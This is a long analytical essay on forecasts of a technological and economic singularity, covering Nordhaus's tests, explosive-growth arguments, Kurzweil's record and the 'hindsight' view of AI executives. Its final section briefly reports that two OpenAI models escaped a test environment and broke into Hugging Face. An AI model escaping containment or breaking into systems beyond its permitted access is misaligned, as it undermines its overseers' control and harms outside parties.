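Models can be made to produce almost any future, so William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate, used *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) to look for signs of one in economic statistics. He uses "singularity" to mean economic growth that accelerates without limit once computers and information can readily replace other inputs. He worked out tests of what the data should look like as that point approached, and a forum post, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, summarises six of them.

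| Sign of an approaching economic singularity | What Nordhaus found in American data |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It had slowed |
| Capital's share of income heads towards 100% | The share was rising by about half a percentage point a year |
| Capital goods become very cheap | Prices outside computing were falling slowly |
| The stock of capital grows much faster than output | It was shrinking slightly relative to output |
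| Information technology dominates the capital stock | Its share was rising, but dominance was more than a century away |
| Wage growth speeds up | It had slowed |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, because four of the six signs were missing and the other two implied a date at least a hundred years away.

On one test, the evidence has changed since Nordhaus wrote, because information technology is now taking over new investment faster. Americans spend about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, on data centres and the equipment inside them, according to *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) by Jason Furman, a former chief economic adviser to President Obama. Business investment is at its highest share of GDP since 1982. But Furman also finds that all other private investment has fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, whereas a general surge of capital would be expected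 to raise it.

The capital share has kept rising at about the same pace as before. Jones and Tonetti put it at 33% of income in private business in 2000 and 42% in 2023. At that rate it would take about another 150 years to reach 100%. Some capital goods have become more expensive. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a study by Federal Reserve staff, found that demand from data centres had pushed up the price of memory chips. It also found only small and mixed effects on the labour market, so there is little sign yet of the wage boom in Nordhaus's last test.

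The tests are better at detecting an explosion already under way than at ruling out a later one. Extending a slow trend will give a distant date even if the trend is about to bend, and Jones and Tonetti's indistinguishable futures show that a bend can stay hidden for a long time. Their model also undermines the capital-share test. In one version of the fast run, growth explodes while capital's share settles at around 36%, because the few remaining human tasks become so valuable that labour keeps most of the income.

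### The case for explosive growth

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), the review that answered the diminishing-returns objection, gives three arguments that growth would explode if AI could do most human work.

Their main argument is that a larger economy produces more ideas, which make it grow further. Twice as many factories and workers can make about twice as much, and the additional ideas raise the output of every factory. Growth then accelerates if two numbers add up to more than 1. The first is the return to research r for the whole economy, which is about 0.32 based on data from Bloom and his co-authors. The second measures how output responds when a society expands all the inputs it can build, including AI workers. It equals 1 if doubling those inputs doubles output, and anything above 0.68 is enough for growth to accelerate. Growth could therefore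 explode in the wider economy even with an r far below 1, the threshold for software alone.

A second argument does not depend on new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that computing power equal to a human brain's cost about $15,000 a year at 2023 prices. If one such system could replace an average American worker, an economy that invested at least 20% of its output would grow by more than 30% a year just by building more of them. The estimate of the brain's computing power is very uncertain, and with a figure ten times higher, explosive growth looked unlikely at those prices. They expected hardware prices to fall enough to make up the difference within a decade or two. They left out the cost of robots, which matters because much human work is physical.

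The third argument is that automation would bring a large one-off gain in output even with weak links. If machines have effectively unlimited capacity on 90% of tasks, and everyone they replace moves to the remaining 10%, output rises by a factor of 10^(1/(1 − σ)).

| σ | Total gain in output | Yearly growth if it takes 10 years | Yearly growth if it takes 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 27-fold | 39% | 12% |
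| 0.5 | 100-fold | 58% | 17% |
| 0.7 | About 2,150-fold | 115% | 29% |

Even with Jones and Tonetti's low σ, growth would be explosive if machines took over the 90% in a decade. If they took thirty years, growth would be very fast but below the threshold for explosive growth. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how quickly machines will take over, and whether anyone can build enough chips and robots to give them nearly unlimited capacity. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most 100 million human-equivalent workers.

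They then went through nine objections and gave each a rough chance of preventing explosive growth.

| Objection | Chance that it blocks explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Regulation holds AI back | 10–33% |
| Land, energy or other inputs run short | 10–33% |
| Automation spreads slowly across tasks | 10–33% |
| People can't get AI to do reliably what they want | 10–33% |
| Official statistics miss the growth | 10–33% |
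| Research proves harder than expected | 1–10% |
| People prefer goods and services made by people | 1–10% |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | 1–10% |
| Physical limits stop growth | 1–10% |

Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not" (33% to 66%) if AI able to do most human work is developed in that time. This is higher than the table suggests. If the nine objections were independent and each had the middle probability of its range, the chance that none of them succeeded would be only about 24%. They justify the higher figure by arguing that the objections tend to succeed or fail together, because if many intelligent machines are good at getting round one bottleneck, they are probably good at getting round others. This is reasonable, but it makes the conclusion depend heavily on a judgement about how useful intelligence is,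 which is much of what the two sides disagree about.

The FAI essay argues that the feedback need not add up across a whole economy. A pizzeria may become more efficient as it sells more pizza, but its customers eventually want hamburgers, and better ways of making pizza don't necessarily help with those. The essay also raises the question of who would buy the output if AI workers replaced the people who earn wages. Owners of capital could buy much of it, and Erdil and Besiroglu note that AI systems might someday own property and spend money. They add that energy use, chip production or military strength could explode even if human tastes held back GDP. The essay still predicts a dramatic acceleration, but not sustained growth of 30% a year.

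### How fast people take up AI

All three arguments for explosive growth depend on people putting AI to work once it exists. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor questioned this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They described AI as a tool whose effects spread only as fast as people and organisations change, not a separate species that acts on society from outside. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term does not mean unimportant. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way their staff worked.

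Their views have since moved closer to those of the people they criticise. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and take recursive self-improvement seriously. They still think organisations will determine the pace of change. They place themselves between people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and people who want to fit AI into existing institutions without changing them.

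Medicine is their example. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. Kapoor and his co-authors think the discussion should start with this delay, where sceptics often end it, because people can change some of its causes. Regulators could, for instance, accept more testing by computer simulation. A country could remove some of the weak links by reforming its institutions, so their argument is less of a prediction of slow growth than it first appears.

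They also doubt that AI can yet do the open-ended research that an explosion of ideas would need. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. They plan to repeat the test as models improve.

Erdil and Besiroglu think the rewards would overwhelm most barriers. Between the 1780s and the 1840s, England banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery, but smugglers took both abroad until Parliament lifted the bans. The failure of the bans shows how hard it is to contain a valuable technology. But a sixty-year delay would be long enough to turn an economic explosion into ordinary growth, and a country that kept AI out of its own hospitals and courts would be restricting its use at home, not its export.

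### What the figures show in 2026

So far AI has affected the American economy mainly through spending. Furman used the Federal Reserve's large economic model to estimate the effect of the boom in data centres. By the third quarter of 2026 the boom had raised spending on them by 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Most of the equipment is imported, and imports don't count towards GDP. Including the effect of the rise in share prices that came with the boom, the gain is about 0.6%. These are one-off increases in the level of GDP, not yearly additions to growth.

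Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* reports a projection that AI spending will total $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. That would average 3.63% of American GDP a year, a larger share of the economy than the railway, highway or telecommunications booms took. In Furman's simulation, losing both the AI boom and the gains in AI shares would cut growth by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second.

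An economic explosion would need a rise in productivity, which Furman's estimate leaves out. He believes a small rise has begun but calls the signs "debatable and not large". As a baseline, US output per hour grew by 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 and by 1.6% a year since, according to ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025). Productivity growth doubled in 2025, and the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson thinks AI's "liftoff" has begun (Ma 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). But Carollo and his colleagues at the Federal Reserve think the pickup probably reflects causes that predate generative AI, and they found that most firms use AI little or not at all.

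Brynjolfsson's reading depends on a pattern called the productivity J-curve, which Liberty Street Economics (2026), a publication of the New York Federal Reserve, also describes. Firms adopting a major technology first spend money and staff time on training and reorganisation. The statistics record these costs but not most of the value of what the firms are building, so measured productivity dips before it climbs. The pattern is plausible, but it is hard to test until the climb is well under way, because both weak and strong figures fit it.

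Forecasts for the near future are modest too. Jones and Tonetti cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, and a reply by Aghion and Simon Bunel that puts the figure at 0.7. Both date from before AI agents could finish tasks that take people hours, so they may well be too low. But the higher estimate implies an economy about 7% larger after ten years, while explosive growth would make it almost fourteen times as large.

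## Kurzweil's argument from accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil's case for the singularity starts from the history of technology and does not depend on a moment when machines take over AI research. He holds that technological change as a whole speeds up smoothly, because people use each generation of tools to make the next. On this view, the singularity is the period when change becomes too fast for an unaided human mind to follow. Kurzweil dates it to 2045.

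Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, gave two reasons for the speed-up. Better methods from one stage help to build the next, as when engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. Success also attracts money, which raises the growth rate. He put both into a simple model. Computing power per dollar rises in proportion to knowledge of how to build computers, and that knowledge grows with the total amount of computing people do. The model gives exponential growth if spending stays constant and doubly exponential growth if spending grows exponentially. Doubly exponential growth is faster but still finite on every date.

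*The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) defines the singularity as a future period of technological change so fast that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". The 2024 sequel kept his dates, including 2029 for human-level AI, but shifted the emphasis to the merger of people with computers.

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil argues that the overall rate of progress doubles every ten years, so the twenty-first century will see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. That figure is too high even if the doubling is right. It matches the total from counting each whole decade at its final pace (2, 4, 8 and so on, up to 1,024 times the pace of 2000). If the pace rises smoothly, the total is about 14,800 years.

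The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, a supplement to one of his books, objects that this reasoning "quickly veers into the absurd". Kurzweil had written that the next twenty years' worth of progress would take fourteen years and the twenty after that would take seven. If the times kept halving, they would add up to 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028. But if the pace doubles every decade, successive twenty-year portions of progress take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and the total grows without limit. Bess's objection therefore applies more to Kurzweil's loose wording than to his law. Ord reports that Kurzweil himself thought a true mathematical singularity unlikely.

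### A century of computing per dollar

Kurzweil's strongest evidence is a graph of 49 calculators and computers, plotted by calculations per second per $1,000 in constant dollars. It begins with the electromechanical machines that tabulated the 1890 American census, followed by machines built with relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. Moore's law covers only the integrated circuits, so the trend began long before it.

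Kurzweil also fitted a formula to these machines, so the trend can be checked against later ones. The formula gives about 2.5 billion calculations a second per $1,000 in 2000 and about 5 × 10^15 in 2022. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card released in 2022 for $1,599 (a little under $1,000 in 2000 dollars), did about 8 × 10^13 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. On this rough comparison, the formula's figure for 2022 was about sixty times too high, and the card performed at the level the formula gives for 2016.

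The gain since 2000 was still about 35,000-fold, or a doubling every year and a half. That is fast, but slower than the yearly doubling Kurzweil reported in 2001, and his formula required the doubling time to keep shrinking. The evidence since then supports exponential growth but counts against his claim that the growth rate itself would keep rising.

Computing is also only one technology, and Kurzweil's law covers all of them. The LessWrong article *Review of Kurzweil The Singularity Is Near* suggests that he may have chosen examples that fit, though a commenter fairly objected that the review named no counterexamples. One counterexample is that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research has fallen steeply since the 1950s.

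### The milestone chart

Kurzweil plots milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer to show acceleration over billions of years. The horizontal axis gives how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis gives the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples. The time between milestones falls from two billion years, between the origin of life and complex cells, to fourteen years, between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. The points lie close to a straight line.

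Such a line can appear even if nothing has sped up. If something important had happened every ten years for a million years, but people had forgotten most of the older events, a historian might list only three from each tenfold stretch of time, and that list would produce the same kind of line.

| How long ago | Events that happened | Events listed | Average gap between listed events |
|---|---|---|---|
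| 10 to 100 years | 9 | 3 | 30 years |
| 100 to 1,000 years | 90 | 3 | 300 years |
| 1,000 to 10,000 years | 900 | 3 | 3,000 years |
| 10,000 to 100,000 years | 9,000 | 3 | 30,000 years |
| 100,000 to 1 million years | 90,000 | 3 | 300,000 years |

On Kurzweil's axes, the listed events form a straight line even though the true pace never changed. The axes also exclude some contrary evidence. If an event happened fifty years ago and the next one has already occurred, the gap must be under fifty years, so recent events can never show long gaps.

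Much of the data came from the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis, who became one of Kurzweil's sharpest critics. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) lists 28 milestones between the big bang and the internet. On average each is about 2.2 times as old as the next, or roughly three milestones per tenfold increase in age, as in the invented example. Playing devil's advocate, Modis suggests that fading memory could by itself explain the whole pattern. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on the list, and he wondered whether people a thousand years from now would know what Facebook was, or even the internet.

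Kurzweil had tried to answer the charge of selective choice in advance. He combined fifteen lists of major events, from sources that included the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and argued that the trend did not depend on his own selection. Modis (2006), in *The Singularity Myth*, replied that several of the lists were weak or dependent on one another. Modis had supplied the dates for one list and guessed the contents of another, and a third was an average of thirteen of the others. One source was a biology professor's class assignment on the internet. Even better lists would be biased toward recent events, because the people who compile them remember those events best.

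The writer Kevin Kelly, in his online book The Technium, cited an attempt to extend the line on Kurzweil's chart. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, called the extension "utterly invalid", because a logarithmic axis of time before the present cannot continue into the future. He said the charts showed only that acceleration had occurred. This is a sensible limit, but it means that the chart does not support the date of 2045, which depends on the trend in computing. The fading-memory objection weakens even the claim that acceleration has occurred. Better evidence for long-run acceleration comes from estimates of world population and output, which do not depend on anyone's list of memorable events.

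Modis extrapolated the milestones by numbering them in order and fitting a curve to the change each one brought. An exponential curve placed the next ones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. By 2022 a new milestone would arrive every six days, and change would become infinite less than a year later. The gaps between milestones shrink by a constant factor, which satisfies Ord's Zeno condition, so the fit produces the kind of infinity that Kurzweil rejects. An S-shaped curve fitted the data slightly better and placed the next milestones in 2033 and 2078.

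About twenty years after publishing the original data, Modis noted in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that none of the early milestones had appeared. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) then counted AI as a milestone comparable to the internet. The two are about thirty years apart, while the exponential fit had predicted a gap of fourteen years and the S-curve thirty-eight. The result is closer to the S-curve, but it is weak evidence for either because Modis decides what counts as a milestone. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) still expects the rise in novelty to slow soon.

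### Every technology levels off

Modis's broader objection is that nothing in nature grows exponentially for ever. Growth usually follows the logistic law:

dX/dt = aX(1 − X/M)

Here X is the size reached so far, M is the ceiling, and a is the growth rate at the start. While X is small compared with M, the bracket is close to 1 and growth looks exponential. Growth is fastest when X reaches half of M, then slows towards zero. X therefore follows an S-curve, like the number of rabbits in a fenced field.

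It is hard to detect the ceiling of an S-curve from its early part. When a quantity is at 1% of its ceiling, an exponential that matches the start of the curve is only about 1% too high. At 13% it is 15% too high, and at the halfway point it is twice the true value. Modis estimates that a trend that has only just begun to bend visibly has about a sevenfold increase left.

Modis estimated how close the ceiling is by borrowing Kurzweil's claim that technology is reaching the "knee" of its curve. He placed the knee at between 7% and 13% of the final ceiling in American oil production, Moore's law and world population, which leaves at most a fourteenfold rise. But an exponential has no knee, as Modis points out, so the method depends on a point picked by eye. It has already failed for chips. In 2012 Modis expected the number of transistors on a chip to grow less than eightfold before the trend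 ended, but the best chips of 2022 had 114 billion, about 38 times as many as the Intel processor he used as a test case.

Kurzweil accepts that each technology levels off, but argues that a new one then takes over, so a chain of S-curves adds up to continuing exponential growth. His strongest example is computing. By his formula, performance per dollar rose more than 100 trillion times during the twentieth century, an average of a little under a thousandfold for each of five successive technologies.

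Kurzweil's argument works only if each technology's successor arrives on time. If each technology improves performance a thousandfold over twenty years and there are no delays, performance doubles every two years. If every successor is ten years late, the average doubling time is three years, and if one never arrives, growth stops. Kurzweil expected three-dimensional circuits to take over during the 2010s and thought carbon nanotubes a promising way to build them. Manufacturers have since stacked some components, but they still build their leading chips from silicon transistors.

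Modis replies that a chain of S-curves can also have a ceiling. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four bursts over three centuries, which together formed one larger S-curve because there are only so many stable elements to find. Computing must have a ceiling too, but the known physical limits are many doublings away. The S-curve objection therefore rules out endless growth, but it doesn't show that growth will end before 2045.

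### How the forecasts have done

Kurzweil attached dates to many of his claims, which makes them easier to check than those of most other advocates of the singularity. These claims come from the 2001 essay and the opening chapter of the 2005 book.

| Forecast | Made in | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's law ends by 2019 | 2001 | Wrong: transistor counts were still rising in 2022 |
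| Computers read and model documents on their own by the 2010s | 2001 | Broadly right, a few years late |
| A $1,000 computer matches the brain by about 2020 | 2001 | Wrong on his estimate of the brain: the 2022 graphics card had under 1% of the capacity |
| Supercomputers match the brain by 2010 | 2005 | Nearly right: Japan's K computer passed 10^16 operations a second in 2011 |
| Drugs let people eat freely without gaining weight within five to ten years | 2005 | Wrong: the first highly effective weight-loss drugs came later and reduce appetite |
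| Scientists understand every region of the brain in detail within two decades | 2005 | Wrong |
| Effective software models of human intelligence exist by the mid-2020s | 2005 | Partly right, by a different route |
| Nanotechnology makes almost any product from cheap raw materials in the 2020s | 2005 | No such machine exists |
| Computers pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s | 2005 | Right for short conversations |

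The results for brain capacity depend on an uncertain estimate of the brain's computing speed. Kurzweil put it at 2 × 10^16 calculations a second in 2001, but in 2006 he gave a range of 10^14 to 10^16. The graphics card comes close to the bottom of that range.

In the Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in conversation. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, judges chatted by text for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and picked the model as the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil has a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, running until 2029, on a harder version of the test with two-hour interviews.

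Kurzweil's forecasts about computing and language have been much more accurate than those about biology and manufacturing, which depend on slow physical work. He thought the most promising route to machine intelligence was to copy the design of the brain, though he also mentioned training neural networks. Laboratories instead got there by training networks on enormous amounts of text, while much of the brain remains poorly understood.

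Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 is still open. He has repeatedly said that an AI will then be able to "do everything that any human being can do", as *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him. Today's systems fall well short of that. OpenAI's agents still need help with most of their longer research tasks, and robots struggle with housework. But Kurzweil's date no longer looks eccentric next to Patel's date of 2030, though Erdil's, 2040, is much later.

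### A smooth curve with a date on it

Kurzweil, like Good, expects machines to redesign themselves faster and faster. But Good thought machine designers would break with the human pace of progress, while Kurzweil thinks they will allow the existing trend to continue after it becomes too fast for human researchers. He therefore leaves sixteen years between human-level AI and the singularity, whereas Bostrom's worked model reaches infinity in eighteen months. Those sixteen years are hard to explain if AI systems sharply speed up AI research.

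This smoothness puts Kurzweil closer than other advocates to the gradual view of Altman and of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Kurzweil told Kelly that the singularity "is not a discrete event". He also observed that a short piece of an exponential looks like a straight line, so people judge the future by the recent pace and barely notice the acceleration. He included an essay titled "We are entering the singularity" in *Celebrating*, a collection for the 2005 book's fifteenth anniversary.

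Unlike those who hold the gradual view, Kurzweil names the date in advance and expects some people to feel a sharp break. He wrote that by the 2040s the change would seem to "rupture the fabric of human history", at least to anyone who had not enhanced their brain.

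## The view that the singularity will be recognised only in hindsight

Kurzweil gave the singularity a date and expected many people to feel a sharp break when it came. Several people who run AI laboratories now describe a different experience. They expect AI to change the world enormously, but they think each year of the change will feel fairly normal and that people will grasp its size only when they look back. This hindsight view sounds like a single idea, but it combines four separate claims:

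- Continuity: AI and its effects grow along a smooth curve, without a sudden jump.
- Adjustment: people get used to each advance, so life keeps feeling ordinary.
- Onset: the period has already begun.
- Late naming: people will recognise the period as the singularity only afterwards.

Each claim can be true without the others. Growth could be smooth and still too fast for anyone to get used to, as it would be if AI doubled in capability every week. People can also adjust to a jump, as chess players did after a computer beat the world champion. A process that has already begun can still end in a jump, as a fuse burns steadily until the explosion. The era could also be named late even if the other claims were false. A sudden breakthrough in a secretive laboratory might go unrecognised for years, and a singularity that starts in 2040 might get its name in 2070.

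The claim that the singularity has begun is hard to reconcile with the claim that it will be recognised only in hindsight, because anyone who says it has begun has already recognised it. The two claims are consistent only if the second is a forecast of what most people will say later.

### What its holders have claimed

Altman took up the idea in a 2017 blog post, *The Merge*, eight years before he called the singularity gentle. He suggested that people had stopped using the word "singularity" partly because it implies a single moment, while the merging of people and machines seemed gradual and therefore hard to notice. He thought the merge had begun a few years earlier, because phones directed what people did and social media feeds determined how they felt. This standard is loose enough that the merge could also be dated to the arrival of television.

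Altman's June 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, makes the fullest case. "This is how the singularity goes", he wrote, "wonders become routine, and then table stakes." In his example, people are amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph, and soon wonder when it will write a beautiful novel. He expected the process to feel "impressive but manageable", and predicted that people in the 2030s would still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. These are weak tests of continuity with the present, since people did all of them three thousand years ago. The idea that the singularity will be recognised in hindsight appears only in a mild form, in his remark that people will look back in a few decades and see that gradual changes "amounted to something big".

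By July 2026 Altman was using the name himself rather than leaving it to later generations. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he told the *Relentless* podcast, adding, "This is the moment," according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. He still denied that any single event had marked the turning point. But The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism* quotes him describing a decisive period in which "the curve can go one way or another". This curve, which choices can still bend, is quite different from the one smooth curve of his essay.

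Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, has mostly asserted that the singularity has begun. In February 2025 he said humanity was on its event horizon, and from January 2026 he wrote that it had arrived. He repeated this on 22 July and again about a week later, when he wrote that AI was "already superhuman at many things", as Axios reported in *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). He does not explain in any of these posts whether he expects a smooth curve or a jump.

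Demis Hassabis, who was chief executive of Google DeepMind until August 2026 and is now its chair, comes closest to the strict form of the hindsight view. In May 2026 he closed Google's developer conference by saying, "We're at the foothills of the singularity." He said afterwards that he took the word to mean "the era that we're in" (Albergotti, 2026, *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*). At Stanford that week, he said that in perhaps ten years people will realise that they were standing in the foothills in 2026 (transcript in McDowell, 2026).

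At Stanford he defined the singularity slightly differently, as the era "in and around" the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. He expects AGI in 2030, give or take a year. Depending on the definition, the singularity is therefore either already here or about four years away.

Hassabis and Altman agree on much of the forecast but draw opposite lessons from it. Hassabis expects ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, and said he chose the word because society does not have long to prepare. Altman writes in his essay that people can adapt to almost anything.

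| Speaker | Continuity | Adjustment | Onset | Late naming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2017 | Yes | Change is hard to notice | Yes, for the "merge" | No clear claim |
| Altman, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | In a mild form |
| Altman, July 2026 | Yes | No clear claim | Yes | No, he names it now |
| Hassabis, 2026 | Broadly yes | No, he urges preparation | The approach has begun | Yes, in about ten years |
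| Musk, 2026 | No clear claim | No clear claim | Yes | No, he names it now |

### Why life can feel ordinary

Altman's evidence that people adjust comes from recent memory. He asks readers to compare how near-AGI by 2025 would have sounded in 2020 with how those five years actually felt. Most people would probably say the years felt fairly normal.

Freddie deBoer rejects the conclusion, but *We Are (Still) Living in the Long Boring* provides better evidence for it. Responding to an essay that declared the singularity had already happened, he argues that the great changes in daily life came between about 1870 and 1970. Of every thousand American babies, about 100 died before their first birthday in 1900, about 20 in 1970 and a little under six now. The fall between 1900 and 1970 averaged only about 2.3% a year, too gradual for any family to notice from one year to the next, yet it made one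 of the most common griefs in human life much rarer.

DeBoer, though, thinks the last thirty years feel ordinary because they have been ordinary. Infant deaths fell by only about two per thousand births over that time. If life in 2026 feels ordinary, that could likewise mean either that people have adjusted to AI or that AI has not yet changed much for them.

Altman has supplied evidence for the second explanation. In August 2026 he told the podcaster David Senra that after GPT-4 appeared in 2023 he had expected rapid upheaval in the software industry but had underestimated the inertia of people and the economy, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026). He still opens his email, copies and pastes, and keeps a to-do list much as he has for twenty years, although he has access to OpenAI's coding agent. If many people likewise have yet to adjust, the gap between what AI can do and what they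 use it for may be growing, and they could face a great deal of change at once when it closes.

Ordinary life is therefore weak evidence about whether the singularity has begun. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that it has begun, and expects life to be ordinary with 90% probability if it has and 99% if it has not. Observing ordinary life should lower their estimate that it has begun only from 50% to about 48%. By the same reasoning, Altman cannot treat ordinary life as evidence for his view, because a world without a singularity would feel at least as normal.

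### Crossing a horizon without noticing

Nick Bostrom told Business Insider that it may be impossible to know exactly when we cross into the singularity. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes him comparing it to falling into a black hole. The traveller crosses the event horizon, the boundary beyond which not even light can escape, while "everything still seems the same as before".

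Physics supports him, provided the black hole is big enough. A person in free fall feels no weight, and under general relativity no experiment in a small enough laboratory can detect the moment of crossing. The traveller can feel only the tidal force, the difference between gravity's pull on the head and on the feet. For a body of length L at distance r from the centre of a black hole of mass M, this difference is

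2GML / r³

where G is the gravitational constant. The horizon lies at r = 2GM/c², with c the speed of light, so a heavier black hole has a wider horizon, and the tidal force there shrinks with the square of the mass. The table assumes a traveller two metres long who falls in from far away.

| Black hole | Mass, in suns | Difference in pull at the horizon | Time from horizon to centre |
|---|---|---|---|
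| Remnant of a large star | 10 | About 20 million times Earth's gravity | Less than a ten-thousandth of a second |
| Centre of the Milky Way | 4.3 million | About a ten-thousandth of Earth's gravity | About 28 seconds |

The small black hole would kill the traveller well before the horizon. At the large one, the traveller would notice nothing at the horizon but would have only 28 seconds to live. Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* points out that tidal forces tear apart anything that comes near the singularity. The difference in pull would reach ten times Earth's gravity only about a tenth of a second before the end. The comparison therefore supports the adjustment claim for almost the whole fall, but it gives no reassurance about how the fall ends.

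The horizon also resembles an era named in hindsight in a way that Bostrom's remark leaves out. Whether light from a given place will ever escape depends on what falls in later. If an enormous shell of matter were collapsing from all sides, people at its centre could already be inside a horizon while the space around them was still empty and calm. None of their instruments could detect the horizon, because its presence there depends on future events.

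The comparison fails in two ways. A physicist who knows the mass and motion of the infalling matter can calculate in advance where the horizon will form, but nobody has such a calculation for AI. Decisions about AI can also still change the outcome, whereas no decision can do so inside a black hole. Altman himself described a period in which the curve can go either way. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, placed the point of no return in the future. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, he wrote in November 2026 that humanity's actions over the next year would matter greatly for the future world.

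Bostrom did not claim that the crossing has happened. He saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, because current systems do not keep learning on the job. He compared using one to working with a brilliant, well-educated recruit who is always on their first day.

### Smooth does not mean slow

Vinge expected an abrupt change rather than a gentle crossing. In his 1993 lecture, quoted in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, he said the singularity would probably "occur faster than any technical revolution seen so far". He expected the triggering event to surprise perhaps even the researchers involved, and imagined them protesting that their earlier models had been catatonic and that they had only been tweaking some parameters.

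Altman and Vinge disagree about how surprising the singularity will be, but "smooth" does not specify how fast events will go. The AI researcher Paul Christiano separated the two questions in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world economic output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. In a fast takeoff, the one-year doubling comes without a four-year doubling before it.

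Even a slow takeoff can be fast. Suppose world output starts at 100 and grows by 3% in the first year, close to the recent rate, and each year's growth rate after that is roughly one and a half times the previous year's.

| Year | Growth over the year | Output at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 103 |
| 2 | 5% | 108 |
| 3 | 8% | 117 |
| 4 | 12% | 131 |
| 5 | 18% | 154 |
| 6 | 27% | 196 |
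| 7 | 40% | 274 |
| 8 | 60% | 439 |
| 9 | 100% | 878 |

Output more than doubles between the end of year 3 and the end of year 7, and it first doubles within a single year in year 9. This is therefore a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition. A student who starts a four-year degree at the beginning of year 5 graduates into an economy more than three times as large, which doubles again in the following year. Output grows without a sudden jump, but very few schools, courts or pension funds could keep up with it.

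Christiano also argued that a slow takeoff brings more change sooner than a fast one, because somewhat weaker AI systems would transform the economy before the most powerful ones arrived. In a fast takeoff, the world would look fairly normal until the last moment, and the adjustment claim also implies that the present looks normal. An ordinary 2026 is therefore at least as compatible with a fast takeoff as with a slow one.

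A slow takeoff would also be hard to miss at the time. For economic output to double in four years, it must grow by an average of about 19% a year, compared with around 3% recently, and official statistics would show the change within a year or two. Recognition only in hindsight is more plausible for progress inside laboratories, which outsiders see only in part, than for economic change this large.

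Continuous progress also makes it difficult to say when the singularity begins. A steady exponential has no special point, so Altman's picture of one smooth curve leaves no event horizon for anyone to be past. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, told Live Science that people will be able to identify the singularity only in hindsight, but he used the picture of a smooth curve to argue against those who announce it now. People would feel that they were at a critical point anywhere on the curve, and Seth called it "a very bad idea" to treat that feeling as evidence.

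Smooth growth can still carry something past a threshold. Water that warms by one degree a minute boils at a definite time. The share of AI research that machines can do might rise just as evenly, and the pace of research would still change most sharply over the last few percentage points, as human work stopped limiting it. A claim about the singularity's onset would then be a claim about how close AI is to that threshold, which can be tested with evidence from laboratories but not from the shape of the growth curve.

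### Has the word changed its meaning?

The declarations of July 2026 came days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Zahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, explained Altman's remark as a claim that AI could now improve itself and might be hard to control. Altman did not define "singularity" in the remarks Zahn quoted.

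Harsh Shivam argues in *AI singularity explained* that Altman was making "a claim about a word", not about a new capability. Shivam says the singularity used to mean a runaway loop of machines improving machines, and the executives have started using the word for something milder. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Business Insider that he did not think even Altman believed the threshold had been met, noting that Altman expected AI to be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028.

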